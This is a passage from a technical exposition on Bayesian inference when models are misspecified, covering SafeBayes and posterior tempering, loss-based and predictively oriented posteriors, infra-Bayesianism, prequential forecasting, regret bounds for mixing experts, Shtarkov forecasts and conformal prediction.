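Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found similar behaviour in ordinary linear regression, a less artificial setting than an infinite list of clues. They simulated an outcome that depends weakly on the first four of 50 variables, and averaged over models that use the first variable, the first two, and so on. In one experiment, the noise had a variance of 1/40 throughout, as the models assume. In the other, a fair coin decided whether each observation was ordinary, with a noise variance of 1/20, or "easy", with every variable and the outcome equal to zero. The best linear model and the average noise variance are the same in both experiments, and the easy points lie exactly on the true regression surface.

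Over 30 runs, Bayesian averaging did very well without the easy points. With them, it favoured models with far too many variables, and its squared error was around three times that of the best linear model until about 100 observations, after which it slowly recovered. It took longer to recover with 100 candidate variables, which suggests, but does not prove, that it would never recover with infinitely many. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the design to cause trouble and that its relevance to real data needs more study. The effect persisted on a smaller scale when the easy points had a little noise.

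### How a mixture of wrong models gets ahead

The Bayesian forecaster in this experiment performed as it should on the log score. Even if every model is false, its total expected log loss exceeds that of the best single distribution by only a small amount, here about 14 after 100 observations, up to a constant. In a linear model, a distribution with a good log score also has a good squared error, so the forecaster's poor squared error looks like a contradiction.

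The link between the two scores holds for each distribution in the model but fails for mixtures of them. Each linear model has the same noise variance everywhere, but a mixture of many complicated models can have a low predictive variance at zero, where they all agree, and a much higher one elsewhere, where they disagree. This pattern scores very well on the easy points. The mixture imitates the uneven noise that no single model can express, but its average prediction is badly wrong away from zero.

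Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, because a good log score corresponds to a short encoding of the data. Someone who believes the model and prior should find it almost impossible, because under them the chance that the Bayesian forecast beats a parameter value drawn from the prior by $K$ units of log loss is at most $e^{-K}$. In one simulated run, an event with probability below $e^{-30}$ under the model and prior, less than one in ten trillion, had happened by about the 90th observation.

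The coins with biases of 0.4 and 0.6 are a small example of the mechanism. An equal mixture of the two matches a fair coin exactly, although each alone loses 0.020 per toss. The danger arises when the model is not convex, meaning that some mixtures of its members lie outside it. Making the model convex would remove the problem, but for a regression that means allowing mixtures of any number of normal distributions, which Grünwald and van Ommen consider impractical.

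### Tempering and SafeBayes

Their remedy is to weaken the likelihood. A tempered posterior raises it to a power η, usually below one:

$$p_\eta(\theta\mid\text{data})=\frac{p(\text{data}\mid\theta)^{\eta}\,p(\theta)}{\int p(\text{data}\mid\theta')^{\eta}\,p(\theta')\,d\theta'}$$

With η = 1 this is Bayes's rule, and with η = 0 the forecaster never learns. η is also called the learning rate. With η = 1/2, each observation counts as half an observation, so complicated models need more evidence to overcome the prior. In a regression with known noise, tempering changes the estimated coefficients in the same way as multiplying the prior's variance by η.

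SafeBayes is a method for choosing the power from the data. For each candidate power, the forecaster goes through the observations in order, computes the tempered posterior from the earlier ones, and adds up

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \int -\ln p_\theta(y_i)\;p_\eta(\theta\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})\,d\theta$$

SafeBayes chooses the power with the smallest total loss. The usual cumulative log loss averages the forecasts over the posterior before taking the logarithm, so it scores the mixed forecast. SafeBayes scores the forecast from each parameter value and then averages the losses. If the posterior is split evenly between coin biases of 0.4 and 0.6, the mixture's log loss on the next toss is 0.693, but the average loss of the two forecasts is 0.714. The difference disappears when the posterior is concentrated on one value. SafeBayes therefore penalises a posterior that predicts well only by combining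 distributions that predict badly.

Grünwald and van Ommen tried 25 powers between 1 and 1/256. With easy points, SafeBayes needed about twice as many observations to reach the accuracy it had without them, which is reasonable when half the observations carry almost no information. With correct models, it was slightly worse than ordinary averaging. Choosing the power by maximising the marginal likelihood worked terribly, because that criterion again favours the mixture. The supporting theorem, proved by Grünwald in 2012, requires a limit on how strongly any observation can favour one distribution over another, which regressions with normal noise do not satisfy. The theorem applies to an average of the posteriors at all sample sizes so far.

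SafeBayes is no improvement for a forecaster who cares only about the log score, and Grünwald and van Ommen recommend ordinary Bayes in that case. It helps when the analyst needs an accurate regression line or wants to know how large the errors around it will be.

### What tempering repairs

Raising the likelihood to a power can also correct the width of a posterior. In the example where the model assumes a variance of 1 and the true variance is 4, the ordinary posterior variance under a flat prior is $1/n$ after $n$ measurements, a quarter of what it should be. A power of 1/4 makes it $4/n$, so the 95% interval covers the mean 95% of the time instead of 67%. The same power works for the self-repeating coin, where 1,000 tosses carry as much information about the long-run frequency as 250 independent ones.

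A single power cannot correct every parameter. In the earlier example of a normal model and heavy-tailed data, the interval for the mean needs a power of 1 and the interval for the variance needs a power of 1/4. Jewson reviews methods that adjust the shape of the log likelihood instead, so that the whole posterior matches the sandwich variance.

Forecasts change much less. With seven heads in ten tosses and a uniform prior, the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.667 with a power of 1 and 0.567 with a power of 0.1. With 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, these become 0.700 and 0.696. In *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove that if the posterior concentrates, the tempered forecasts for all powers in a fixed range above zero converge on the forecast of the single best-fitting parameter value. They also tried powers from 0.01 to 100 on 1,000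 simulated sets of normal data, and accuracy was nearly the same across most of that range even with moderate sample sizes.

Their proof does not assume a true model, so tempering cannot fix forecasts from a model with the wrong shape. If the best-fitting distribution in the model is badly calibrated, the tempered forecast is too. Pei-Shien Wu and Ryan Martin have suggested tempering a second time, by also raising each parameter value's forecast to the same power and rescaling it. In the variance example, this changes a normal forecast with variance 1 into one with variance 4, the correct variance.

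Small samples are an exception. McLatchie and colleagues found that the power still affected forecasts of success or failure with 100 observations in some data sets. Grünwald and van Ommen's regressions are another exception, because with 50 variables and fewer than 100 observations the posterior has not concentrated. *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces* (2026) reconciles the two results. If the tempered and ordinary posteriors both converge, they converge to the same distributions, even when the model is wrong. The power affects where the posterior ends up only if the conditions for convergence hold for small powers but fail for a power of 1.

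### Updating with a loss instead of a likelihood

Tempering keeps the likelihood but reduces its influence. In *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, Pier Giovanni Bissiri, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker replaced the likelihood with a loss, which removes the need for a model of the data. The analyst chooses a function $\ell(\theta,y)$ that measures how badly θ suits the observation $y$. The quantity to be estimated is the θ with the lowest expected loss under the true distribution of the data. For the median, the loss is $|\theta-y|$.

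They treat the posterior as a decision. Among all distributions ν over θ, the analyst picks the one that minimises

$$\int \ell(\theta,y)\,\nu(\theta)\,d\theta+\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\pi)$$

where π is the prior. The first term rewards a good fit to the data and the second penalises departures from the prior. Combining the two terms under one logarithm gives $\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|\pi_\ell)$ plus a constant, where $\pi_\ell(\theta)\propto e^{-\ell(\theta,y)}\pi(\theta)$. The minimum is therefore at $\nu=\pi_\ell$. If the loss is the log loss of a model, this is Bayes's rule.

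The KL divergence in the second term comes from coherence, the requirement that updating on two observations together gives the same result as updating on one and then the other. A simpler argument leads to the same formula. Suppose the update multiplies the prior by some function $g$ of the loss and rescales the result. Two separate updates multiply the prior by $g(\ell_1)g(\ell_2)$, and a joint update multiplies it by $g(\ell_1+\ell_2)$. If the results always match, $g$ has to be exponential, so $g(\ell)=e^{-w\ell}$ for some constant $w$ that coherence does not determine.

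This gives Bayes's rule a justification that does not require a true model. It also fills the gap that Vassend found in Walker's earlier proposal, which had a prior for the closest parameter value but no likelihood. The argument is persuasive if one accepts the criterion, but it does not by itself improve the posterior. With the log loss and $w=1$, 491 heads in 1,000 tosses still give odds of about 1,500 to 1 for a bias of 0.4 over 0.6.

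Bissiri, Holmes and Walker conclude that analysts no longer need to worry whether a problem is M-closed or M-open. This is right for the weak sense of M-open. In the strong sense, the data have no true law, so no value of θ can be defined as the one with the lowest expected loss. Their formula can still be computed in that case, and they apply it to information that has no probability model, such as an expert's remark that θ is close to zero, which might be expressed as the loss $w\theta^2$.

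The loss determines what the posterior learns about. For the contaminated data, squared error leads to the mean and absolute error to the median, as the normal and double-exponential models did. Jewson describes losses that come from divergences other than KL. One of them, the β-divergence, weights each observation by its probability density under the model, raised to a small power. An observation at 20 then has almost no influence when θ is near 0, and the posterior settles at 0. If the model is true, these losses still lead to the true parameter, but they use the data less efficiently.

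### Coarsened and bagged posteriors

Jeffrey Miller and David Dunson proposed a different reason for tempering. Bayes's rule conditions on the exact data, as though the model had produced them. Their coarsened posterior conditions only on the model producing data whose distribution is close to the observed one. If the analyst measures closeness by KL divergence and puts an exponential prior with rate $\alpha$ on the allowed distance, the result is approximately a tempered posterior with power $\alpha/(\alpha+n)$, where $n$ is the sample size.

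The constant α limits how much the analyst can learn. With α = 100, ten thousand observations count as 99, and no number of observations counts as more than 100. In the variance example with 10,000 measurements, the coarsened posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.1, although the sample mean typically misses the true mean by only 0.02. The extra width reflects doubt about the model. A sensible α is roughly the number of observations it would take to notice the model is wrong. Because a coarsened posterior never concentrates, the theorem about unchanged forecasts does not apply to it.

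Jonathan Huggins and Miller have studied bagged posteriors, which use the data to measure how much a posterior varies. The analyst draws many new data sets from the observed one, with replacement, computes the ordinary posterior for each, and averages these posteriors. For a mean, the variance of the result is the ordinary posterior variance plus the sandwich variance. With 100 measurements in the variance example, it is 0.01 + 0.04, and the 95% interval covers the mean about 97% of the time. The drawback is that the variance would be twice as large as necessary if the model were true. Bagging also makes the model probabilities less extreme in the two-coin example. After 491 heads in 1,000 tosses, the bagged probability of the 0.4 model is about 0.71, close to the 72% chance that 0.4 is the closer value.

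### Posteriors aimed at prediction

All of these methods except coarsening still narrow down to one parameter value, and coarsening stays wide without asking which width predicts best. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, change the target. With the log score, the ordinary posterior is the distribution $Q$ that minimises the left-hand expression below, and theirs minimises the right-hand one:

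$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\int \ln p_\theta(y_i)\,dQ(\theta)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\pi)}{n}\qquad\qquad -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ln\int p_\theta(y_i)\,dQ(\theta)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\pi)}{n}$$

The logarithm is now outside the integral, so the new criterion scores the mixed forecast. It resembles stacking, but applied to the parameter values within a model and with a penalty for moving away from the prior. SafeBayes does the opposite and gives no credit for mixing, since it aims for a good single parameter value rather than a good mixed forecast.

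If the model is true, the predictively oriented posterior narrows to the true parameter much as the ordinary posterior does. If a mixture of the model's distributions can match the true distribution, it converges on that mixture. For a fair coin, it divides its weight equally between 0.4 and 0.6. For the contaminated data, it puts 95% of its weight near 0 and 5% near 20. In the variance example, it approaches a normal distribution for θ with variance 3, whose mixture of unit-variance forecasts has the correct variance of 4. In one of McLatchie and colleagues' simulated regressions, a coefficient switched at random between +2 and −2. A least-squares fit would settle near 0, which describes none of the observations, whereas their posterior can represent both values.

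When mixing helps, the forecasts provably beat those of the ordinary posterior in large samples. When the model is true, any disadvantage shrinks at least as fast as $\ln(n)/\sqrt n$, up to a constant. If no mixture matches the true distribution, the forecasts remain miscalibrated. The method would not help with the self-repeating coin, because every mixture of independent-toss models still forecasts 1/2 for a single toss.

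McLatchie and colleagues interpret the posterior's weights as the share of the data that each parameter value describes best, so the posterior no longer describes uncertainty about one unknown number. They consider it a virtue that more data do not remove the spread of the weights. A planner who wanted to know the average demand would find the variance of 3 useless. The method also gives up coherence, since no simple rule combines yesterday's posterior with today's observation to give today's posterior.

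The distribution has also been hard to compute, because it has no explicit formula. McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026), in *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors*, approximate it with $m$ copies of the parameter that jointly make a forecast. The joint distribution of the copies has an explicit formula, up to a constant, so standard simulation methods can draw from it. The approximation adds an error to the forecasts that shrinks in proportion to $1/m$, and the analyst can choose $m$.

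### Decisions over a set of laws

An analyst can also leave the posterior unchanged and be cautious when using it to choose an action. Watson and Holmes consider every distribution within some KL distance of the posterior and judge an action by its worst expected loss among them. The worst distribution has density proportional to the posterior density times $e^{\lambda L(a,\theta)}$, where $L(a,\theta)$ is the loss from action $a$ and λ increases with the allowed distance. It therefore gives more probability to the values of θ for which that particular action has a high loss.

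Suppose a model gives a flood a 1% chance each year. A flood would cost 200, and a barrier costs 3 a year. The expected loss without a barrier is 2, so under the model the barrier isn't worth building. Within a KL distance of 0.01 from the model, the chance of a flood could be as high as 2.7%, which makes the worst expected loss 5.4 and the barrier worthwhile. The decision already changes at a distance of 0.0011, where the chance reaches 1.5% and the expected loss equals the cost of the barrier. If 1.5% were the true figure, it would take about 900 years of records for its log score to exceed that of 1% by one unit on average, so no realistic check of the model could show whether the decision not to build is right.

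The method excludes any distribution that gives positive probability to an event the model rules out. Such a distribution has infinite KL divergence from the model, so it lies outside a neighborhood of any finite radius.

The AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed infra-Bayesianism in 2020 for agents that are too small to have the true law of their surroundings among their hypotheses. A hypothesis can be incomplete, such as "every second toss lands heads", which leaves the other tosses unspecified. Each hypothesis stands for the set of all laws consistent with it, and the agent values a plan by its worst expected result over that set. Such an agent can learn to exploit the regular tosses without committing to probabilities for the others, which an ordinary Bayesian would have to do.

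Learning from observations is harder with a set of laws than with a single one. If the agent applies Bayes's rule to each law separately and then looks at the new worst case, it may abandon a plan that was best at the outset. Kosoy and Appel avoid this by also keeping, for each law, the probability it gave to what happened and the expected value under that law from the cases that did not happen. The theory still needs some hypothesis to be true, but an incomplete hypothesis is much easier to get right than a complete law. The drawback is that an agent with very broad hypotheses will guard against possibilities that never occur.

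### Choosing the power or the loss

Every method in this section adds something for the analyst to choose. *On robust Bayesian causal inference* (2025) notes that the data may not naturally estimate the power, and the variance example shows why. Suppose 100 measurements have a sample mean of 0, and the prior is flat. The table gives the power that suits each of three aims.

| Aim | Power | Probability that θ exceeds 0.5 | Expected log loss of the next forecast |
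|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBayes criterion | 1 | 0.0000003 | 2.924 |
| 95% intervals that cover the mean 95% of the time | 1/4 | 0.006 | 2.881 |
| Best log score for the next measurement | about 1/300 | 0.39 | 2.117 |

SafeBayes chooses 1 because the power does not affect the estimated mean here, and a wider posterior only raises the loss averaged over the parameter values. The log score favours a tiny power because an extremely wide posterior makes up for the variance missing from the model. This is consistent with the theorem about unchanged forecasts, because the best power shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ and eventually falls below any fixed positive range. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, found the same difference in simulated regressions that omitted a relevant variable. As the sample grew from 100 to 5,000, SafeBayes chose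 a roughly constant power, whereas the power chosen by cross-validation with the log score fell roughly like $1/n$. They also prove that once the power falls as fast as $1/\sqrt n$, the posterior mean is no longer guaranteed to agree with the best-fitting value in large samples.

Other proposals have not settled how to choose the power. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) cites a comparison by Wu and Martin in which no method handled severe misspecification in every case, although one that targets coverage directly tended to get it right. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) shows that a predictive check cannot help choose the power in the standard linear model with normal noise, because it gives the same result for every power. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) treats the power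 as another unknown parameter and attributes the variety of existing methods to their different goals.

The objection is serious for anyone who wants the posterior to express belief. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* holds that analysts who update with a loss must be prepared to offer odds based on their posterior, like any other Bayesian. The three probabilities in the table cannot all give fair odds on the same event, and only the middle one is close to what someone who knew the variance was 4 would offer.

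Choosing the power is less of a problem for someone with a single purpose, because they can test the power for that purpose. Simulation or resampling can estimate an interval's coverage, and held-out data can score a forecast. Ordinary Bayes also involves a choice, because it sets the power to 1, which is right for every purpose only if the model is true. In the variance example, an analyst who noticed the mismatch would do better to estimate the variance, which gives both nearly correct intervals and nearly correct forecasts with no power to choose.

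## Predicting without assuming a law behind the data

Most of the modified updating rules still aim at a target that is defined only if the data follow a true law. Without such a law, a forecaster can still state probabilities and compare them with what happens, and some guarantees about that comparison hold for every possible sequence of outcomes.

### Judging a forecaster by the record

Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, called his approach to statistics prequential, a blend of "predictive" and "sequential". Under its central rule, the prequential principle, an assessment of a forecaster may use only the forecasts actually issued and the outcomes that followed. It may not depend on how the forecaster arrived at those forecasts or on what they would have forecast if events had gone differently.

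Dawid and Vovk explain in *Prequential probability* that some natural criteria break this rule. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.5 on Monday, it rains, and the forecaster then gives rain 0.8 on Tuesday. A judge might want to compare Tuesday's weather with the probability the forecaster would have given it on Sunday night. That probability depends on what the forecaster would have predicted for Tuesday after a dry Monday, which nobody saw. If that forecast would have been 0.2, the Sunday probability of rain on Tuesday was 0.5, and if it would have been 0.8, the Sunday probability was 0.8. Significance levels usually have the same problem, because they add up the probabilities of data that did not occur.

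Calibration, the total log score and a betting test all respect the principle. In the betting test, a gambler starts with £1, never goes into debt, and bets at odds that the forecaster regards as fair. If the gambler gave the actual outcome probability $q$ and the forecaster gave it $p$, the gambler can bet so that the capital is multiplied by $q/p$. For example, the record of 100 tosses of the self-repeating coin has 79 repeats and 20 switches. Against a forecaster who always gives probability 1/2, a gambler who gives a repeat probability 0.8 multiplies the capital by 1.6 at each repeat and by 0.4 at each switch, and ends with about £147 million. The logarithm of the gambler's capital is the difference between the two total log scores.

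Dawid and Vovk use such games as a foundation for probability theory. They show that a test of forecasts is valid by giving a betting strategy that makes the gambler rich whenever the forecasts fail the test. This argument requires no underlying distribution, so if the data do follow a law, the test is valid whatever that law is. They call this requirement the strong prequential principle, and they call the rule about using only actual forecasts and outcomes the weak prequential principle.

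The principle is easy to apply in practice. *Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014) uses the record of a Chicago weather forecaster who issued 2,820 forecasts for the next 12 hours between 1972 and 1976. The stated probabilities match the observed frequencies well, and a reader can see this without knowing the forecaster's methods. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid calls the principle rather vague, and "a meta-principle more than a principle". But he adds that it is unavoidable in a game without a probability model, because there is nothing to look at besides the forecasts and outcomes.

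### Experts and regret

A record is easier to judge when there is something to compare it with. In the standard game, several experts each announce a probability forecast for the next outcome. The forecaster hears these and announces their own. Nature then reveals the outcome, and everyone incurs a log loss. Nature may choose outcomes by any mechanism, including one designed to make the forecaster do badly. An expert is any source of forecasts, such as a person, a model or a fixed rule, and nobody has to believe that any of them is true. The forecaster's regret is their total loss minus that of the expert with the lowest total loss.

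Suppose the forecaster gives expert $k$ a starting weight $w_k$, with the weights adding up to one. In round $t$, expert $k$ gives the outcome $y_t$ probability $p_{k,t}(y_t)$. The forecaster announces the weighted average of the experts' forecasts and then updates the weights by Bayes's rule:

$$m_t(y_t)=\sum_k w_{k,t}\,p_{k,t}(y_t),\qquad w_{k,t+1}=\frac{w_{k,t}\,p_{k,t}(y_t)}{m_t(y_t)}$$

By the second formula, the weight after $n$ rounds is the starting weight times the product of the expert's probabilities, divided by the product of the forecaster's. Since the weights still add up to one,

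$$\prod_{t=1}^n m_t(y_t)=\sum_k w_k\prod_{t=1}^n p_{k,t}(y_t)\;\ge\; w_k\prod_{t=1}^n p_{k,t}(y_t)$$

The inequality holds because a sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them. Taking logarithms and changing the sign gives

$$\text{forecaster's total loss}\;\le\;\text{total loss of expert }k+\ln\frac{1}{w_k}$$

The proof does not average over possible data, so the bound holds for every sequence, at every length, and for every expert. With 100 equally weighted experts, the forecaster's total log loss exceeds the best expert's by at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats (the unit of log loss under natural logarithms). With a million experts, the limit is 13.8 nats. *Scale-free Unconstrained Online Learning for Curved Losses* (2022) notes that the experts' forecasts may vary arbitrarily over time.

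No forecaster can guarantee an excess log loss below ln 100 against every group of 100 experts. If each expert is certain of a different sequence, the forecaster must give at least one of those sequences a probability of 1/100 or less, and that sequence may occur. In the betting test, the mixture's bound of ln 100 means a gambler who copies one of the 100 experts can never turn £1 into more than £100 by betting against the mixture.

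*Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating* (2014) examines which losses allow regret to stay constant however many rounds there are. Squared error is one such loss. *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009) gives a method whose regret against N experts is at most ln(2N) under log loss and half that under squared error, using the same forecasts for both. Under absolute error, the worst-case regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds.

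### What the bound gives model averaging

If the experts are the posterior predictive forecasts of a list of models, the forecaster's rule is BMA, and the bound provides the justification that Clarke and Yao's weights on actions lacked. With 100 models given equal prior weight, BMA's average loss over 10,000 observations exceeds the best model's by at most 0.0005 per observation, even if an adversary chooses the data.

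The comparison, however, is with the best single model. Suppose two weather services forecast rain for events that alternate between the coast and inland. The coastal service gives probability 0.9 to the actual outcome of every coastal event and 0.5 to that of every inland event, and the inland service does the reverse. Over 1,000 events, each service has a total loss of 399. BMA's weights shift towards the coastal service after each coastal event, just before an inland one, and shift back after the inland event. Its total loss is also 399. A fixed half-and-half mixture gives every outcome probability 0.7 and has a total loss of 357.

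BMA's regret guarantee holds here, since its regret is zero. As with the two coins, it did worse than the fixed mixture because it scores each expert separately.

### Matching the best mixture

Thomas Cover solved the problem of matching the best mixture for stock investing in *Universal Portfolios* (1991). His investor spreads money over several stocks and trades every day to restore fixed proportions. The best proportions in hindsight do at least as well as the best single stock, and Cover found a way to grow money at nearly the same rate as those proportions without hindsight.

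Waxman, Llorente and Djurić (2025) show in *Bayesian Ensembling* that stacking models as the data arrive is the same problem as choosing a portfolio of stocks each day. Each expert corresponds to a stock, and the probability it gave to the outcome corresponds to the factor by which the stock's price changed. The factor by which the investor's wealth grows each day is then the probability the mixture gave to the outcome, and the logarithm of the final wealth is the total log score.

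Cover's method treats every possible set of fixed proportions as an expert. It starts with a prior over the proportions, updates it by Bayes's rule according to how well each set has done, and uses the average. The earlier argument needs a small change, because each exact set of proportions has a prior weight of zero. With two experts, though, all the proportions within about $1/\sqrt n$ of the best do nearly as well as the best over $n$ rounds. Together their prior weight is of the order of $1/\sqrt n$, and the logarithm of its inverse is about $\tfrac12\ln n$. Cover and Ordentlich, in *Universal Portfolios with Side Information*, make this exact. With $m$ experts and a suitable prior, the regret against the best fixed mixture is at most

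$$\frac{m-1}{2}\,\ln(n+1)+\ln 2$$

for every sequence. For the two weather services and 1,000 events, this is 4.1, so Cover's method is certain to lose no more than 361.

In the worst case for this bound, one expert is certain of heads on every toss and the other is certain of tails. After one head and one tail, both experts and BMA have infinite losses, which the bound allows. A fixed mixture of the two experts gives heads a constant probability, like a biased coin. Cover's method with Cover and Ordentlich's prior forecasts heads with probability $(s+\tfrac12)/(n+1)$ after $s$ heads in $n$ tosses, which is similar to Laplace's rule. If the first ten tosses are all heads, Cover's method has a regret of 1.74 against the best bias, compared with 2.40 for Laplace's rule.

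The regret bound for competing with mixtures becomes large when there are many experts. With 100 experts and 1,000 rounds, Cover's bound is 343 nats and BMA's is 4.6, so Cover's guarantee is better only if the best mixture beats the best expert by more than about 338 nats. A forecaster who cannot tell in advance whether it will may treat the two methods as experts and mix them, which adds at most ln 2 nats to the loss of the better method. Waxman and colleagues likewise show that a forecaster can choose between BMA and online stacking with regret that does not grow with the number of rounds.

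Averaging over all possible proportions is slow, and faster methods adjust one set of weights step by step. *Soft-Bayes* (2019) multiplies each expert's weight by

$$1-\eta+\eta\,\frac{p_{k,t}(y_t)}{m_t(y_t)}$$

With η = 1 this is Bayes's rule. After the first coastal event, Bayes's rule moves the coastal service's weight from 0.5 to 0.643, but Soft-Bayes with η = 0.1 moves it only to 0.514. The weights therefore stay near the good half-and-half mixture. The regret bound for Soft-Bayes depends only on the number of experts and rounds, however large the losses become. Waxman and colleagues tested online stacking on combinations of Gaussian processes, Bayesian neural networks and models of financial volatility, and it beat BMA in every case. They also note that, in BMA, a computer may round a very small weight to zero, and that weight can then never rise again.

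### When circumstances change

A fixed mixture of the weather services is still too rigid, because the better service depends on the region. Cover and Ordentlich run a separate copy of the method for each value of the side information, which here is whether the event is on the coast or inland. The regret against the best pair of mixtures, one for each region, is then at most 8.3 over the 1,000 events. The best pair uses only the coastal service on the coast and only the inland service inland. It loses 105, so the forecaster loses at most 114.

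Another solution is to let experts abstain. If the forecaster averages only the forecasts it receives and leaves the weights of abstaining experts unchanged, an abstaining expert has the same effect as one who agrees with the combined forecast. The original bound therefore still applies, and over the rounds when expert $k$ makes a forecast, the forecaster's total loss exceeds that expert's by at most $\ln(1/w_k)$.

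Often nobody can tell why one expert predicts better than another at a given time. Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth published a simple method for this case in 1998. After each Bayesian update, the method takes a small fraction α of every expert's weight and divides it equally among the other experts. This is the same as a Bayesian mixture over all possible schedules of which expert to follow in each round, so the earlier proof still applies. The extra log loss compared with following a particular schedule is at most the logarithm of the inverse of that schedule's prior weight. With 100 experts, 1,000 rounds and a schedule that changes expert three times, this is about 42 nats for α = 0.01 and 39 for the best choice of α. For the coin whose bias changes after 1,000 tosses, the method would return to even odds within several dozen tosses, while BMA takes about 1,000.

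A related approach, which Waxman and colleagues call dynamic model averaging, discounts old evidence by a forgetting factor. All such methods lose some accuracy when nothing changes, because of their flexibility. If one expert is best throughout the 1,000 rounds, sharing weights with α = 0.01 can lose up to 15 nats relative to that expert, compared with up to 4.6 without sharing.

### The Shtarkov forecast

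The mixtures have small regret, but they are not the forecasts with the smallest worst-case regret. Yuri Shtarkov, an information theorist, found those in 1987. Suppose the experts form a family $p_\theta$, such as all biases of a coin, and the game will last a known number of rounds. The forecaster chooses a probability $q(y)$ for each complete sequence $y$. The best expert in hindsight is the one with the best-fitting value $\hat\theta(y)$, so the regret on that sequence is $\ln p_{\hat\theta(y)}(y)-\ln q(y)$. Shtarkov's forecast is proportional to the best expert's probability:

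$$q(y)=\frac{p_{\hat\theta(y)}(y)}{C},\qquad C=\sum_{y}p_{\hat\theta(y)}(y)$$

The Shtarkov forecast, also called normalised maximum likelihood, has regret ln C on every sequence. Any other forecast must give some sequence a smaller probability, because both sets of probabilities add up to one, and its regret on that sequence is larger than ln C. The Shtarkov forecast therefore minimises the worst-case regret.

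Two tosses of a coin, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, can give 00, 01, 10 or 11. If the bias is chosen separately for each sequence to make that sequence as probable as possible, 00 and 11 each have probability 1. For 01 and 10 the best bias is 1/2, which gives each of them probability 1/4. These four probabilities sum to $C=2.5$.

| Sequence | Best expert's probability | Shtarkov forecast | Forecast with a uniform prior |
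|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.333 |
| 01 | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.167 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.333 |
| Worst regret | | ln 2.5 = 0.916 | ln 3 = 1.099 |

If the game lasts three tosses, the sequences 000 and 111 again have a best probability of one. Each of the other six has two results of one kind and one of the other, so its best probability is $(2/3)^2(1/3)=4/27$. The total is $2+6\times 4/27=26/9$, so the forecast gives 000 a probability of 9/26, or 0.346, and 001 a probability of 2/39, or 0.051. These are the only two sequences that start with 00, so the probability of starting with 00 is 0.397, compared with 0.4 in the two-toss game.

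This breaks Kolmogorov's second condition, under which summing over the third toss must give back the probabilities for the first two. Each game length has a valid probability distribution, but no single stochastic process contains them all. Clarke and Yao mention the Shtarkov predictor as an example of this failure, and Clarke and Chanda conjecture it in general terms. As a result, the forecasts depend on when the game will end. After a first tail, the forecast for another tail is 0.8 if two tosses were planned and 0.795 if three were.

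Data streams have no planned end. Chanda, Vinodchandran and Clarke (2024), in *Point Prediction for Streaming Data*, handle this by dividing the Shtarkov forecast for the sequence including the next value by the forecast for the sequence so far. After two tails (00), this ratio is 0.865 for a tail and 0.128 for a head. These add up to about 0.99 rather than 1, so the ratio is not quite a probability forecast. They predict the value with the highest ratio, so the total doesn't matter.

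$C$ can also be infinite, as Clarke and Chanda show for exponential distributions with an unknown rate. For normal experts with a known variance and an unknown mean, they calculate a finite constant, but they leave out the integral over the sample mean. That integral is infinite if outcomes can lie anywhere on the real line, but finite under their assumption that the data are bounded. The Shtarkov prediction in this case is the average of the past values.

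A Bayesian mixture avoids both problems with only slightly higher worst-case regret. It is a single stochastic process, and its forecasts don't depend on the length of the game. For 1,000 coin tosses, the worst-case regret is about 3.7 for Shtarkov's forecast and 4.0 for the mixture with Cover and Ordentlich's prior. Shtarkov's forecast is most useful as a benchmark, since it shows how little a forecaster could reduce worst-case regret by giving up the mixture.

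### Regret is relative

All these bounds compare the forecaster with a chosen group of experts, and every expert in the group may be bad. Suppose 100 experts predict yes-or-no events, and the best of them loses 2 nats per event. Over 1,000 events, a Bayesian mixture could lose 2,005 nats and still satisfy its bound, while predicting 0.5 every time would lose 693 nats. Cover and Ordentlich point out that for any investment strategy, some sequence of market outcomes would leave its money in the worst stocks every day. Their guarantee is then only that keeping fixed proportions in each stock would not have done much better.

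Including simple experts is a sensible precaution. Adding one that always predicts 0.5 raises the bound from ln 100 to ln 101, or by about 0.01 nats, and limits the total loss over the 1,000 events to 698. But no list of experts covers every source. Cover's method can predict the self-repeating coin badly if all the experts treat the tosses as independent, and adding an expert that looks at the previous toss fixes this. As with stacking, forecasters make the best use of what they know about the source when they choose the experts.

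Low regret may also mean little when Nature reacts to the forecasts. If a coin always lands on the side that the forecast gave a probability of at most one half, every method loses at least ln 2 per toss, though an expert who alternated between heads and tails might have predicted the same tosses very well.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction compares possible values of the next outcome with past outcomes instead of using experts. It produces a region that should contain the next outcome with a stated frequency. The analyst chooses a nonconformity score, which measures how strange one value is compared with the others, such as its distance from their average. For each candidate value of the next outcome, the analyst adds it to the record, scores all the values, and calculates the share that are at least as strange as the candidate. The region contains every candidate whose share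 exceeds a chosen level α.

Suppose a shop always forecasts 100 sales, and the score is the size of the error. The largest error in the last 19 days was 14. With α = 0.05, the prediction region excludes a candidate value for tomorrow's sales only if its error would be the largest of all 20, so the region is 86 to 114. If the 20 days are exchangeable, each is equally likely to have the largest error. So the chance that tomorrow has the largest error is 1/20, or less if there can be ties, and the region contains tomorrow's sales with probability at least 95%.

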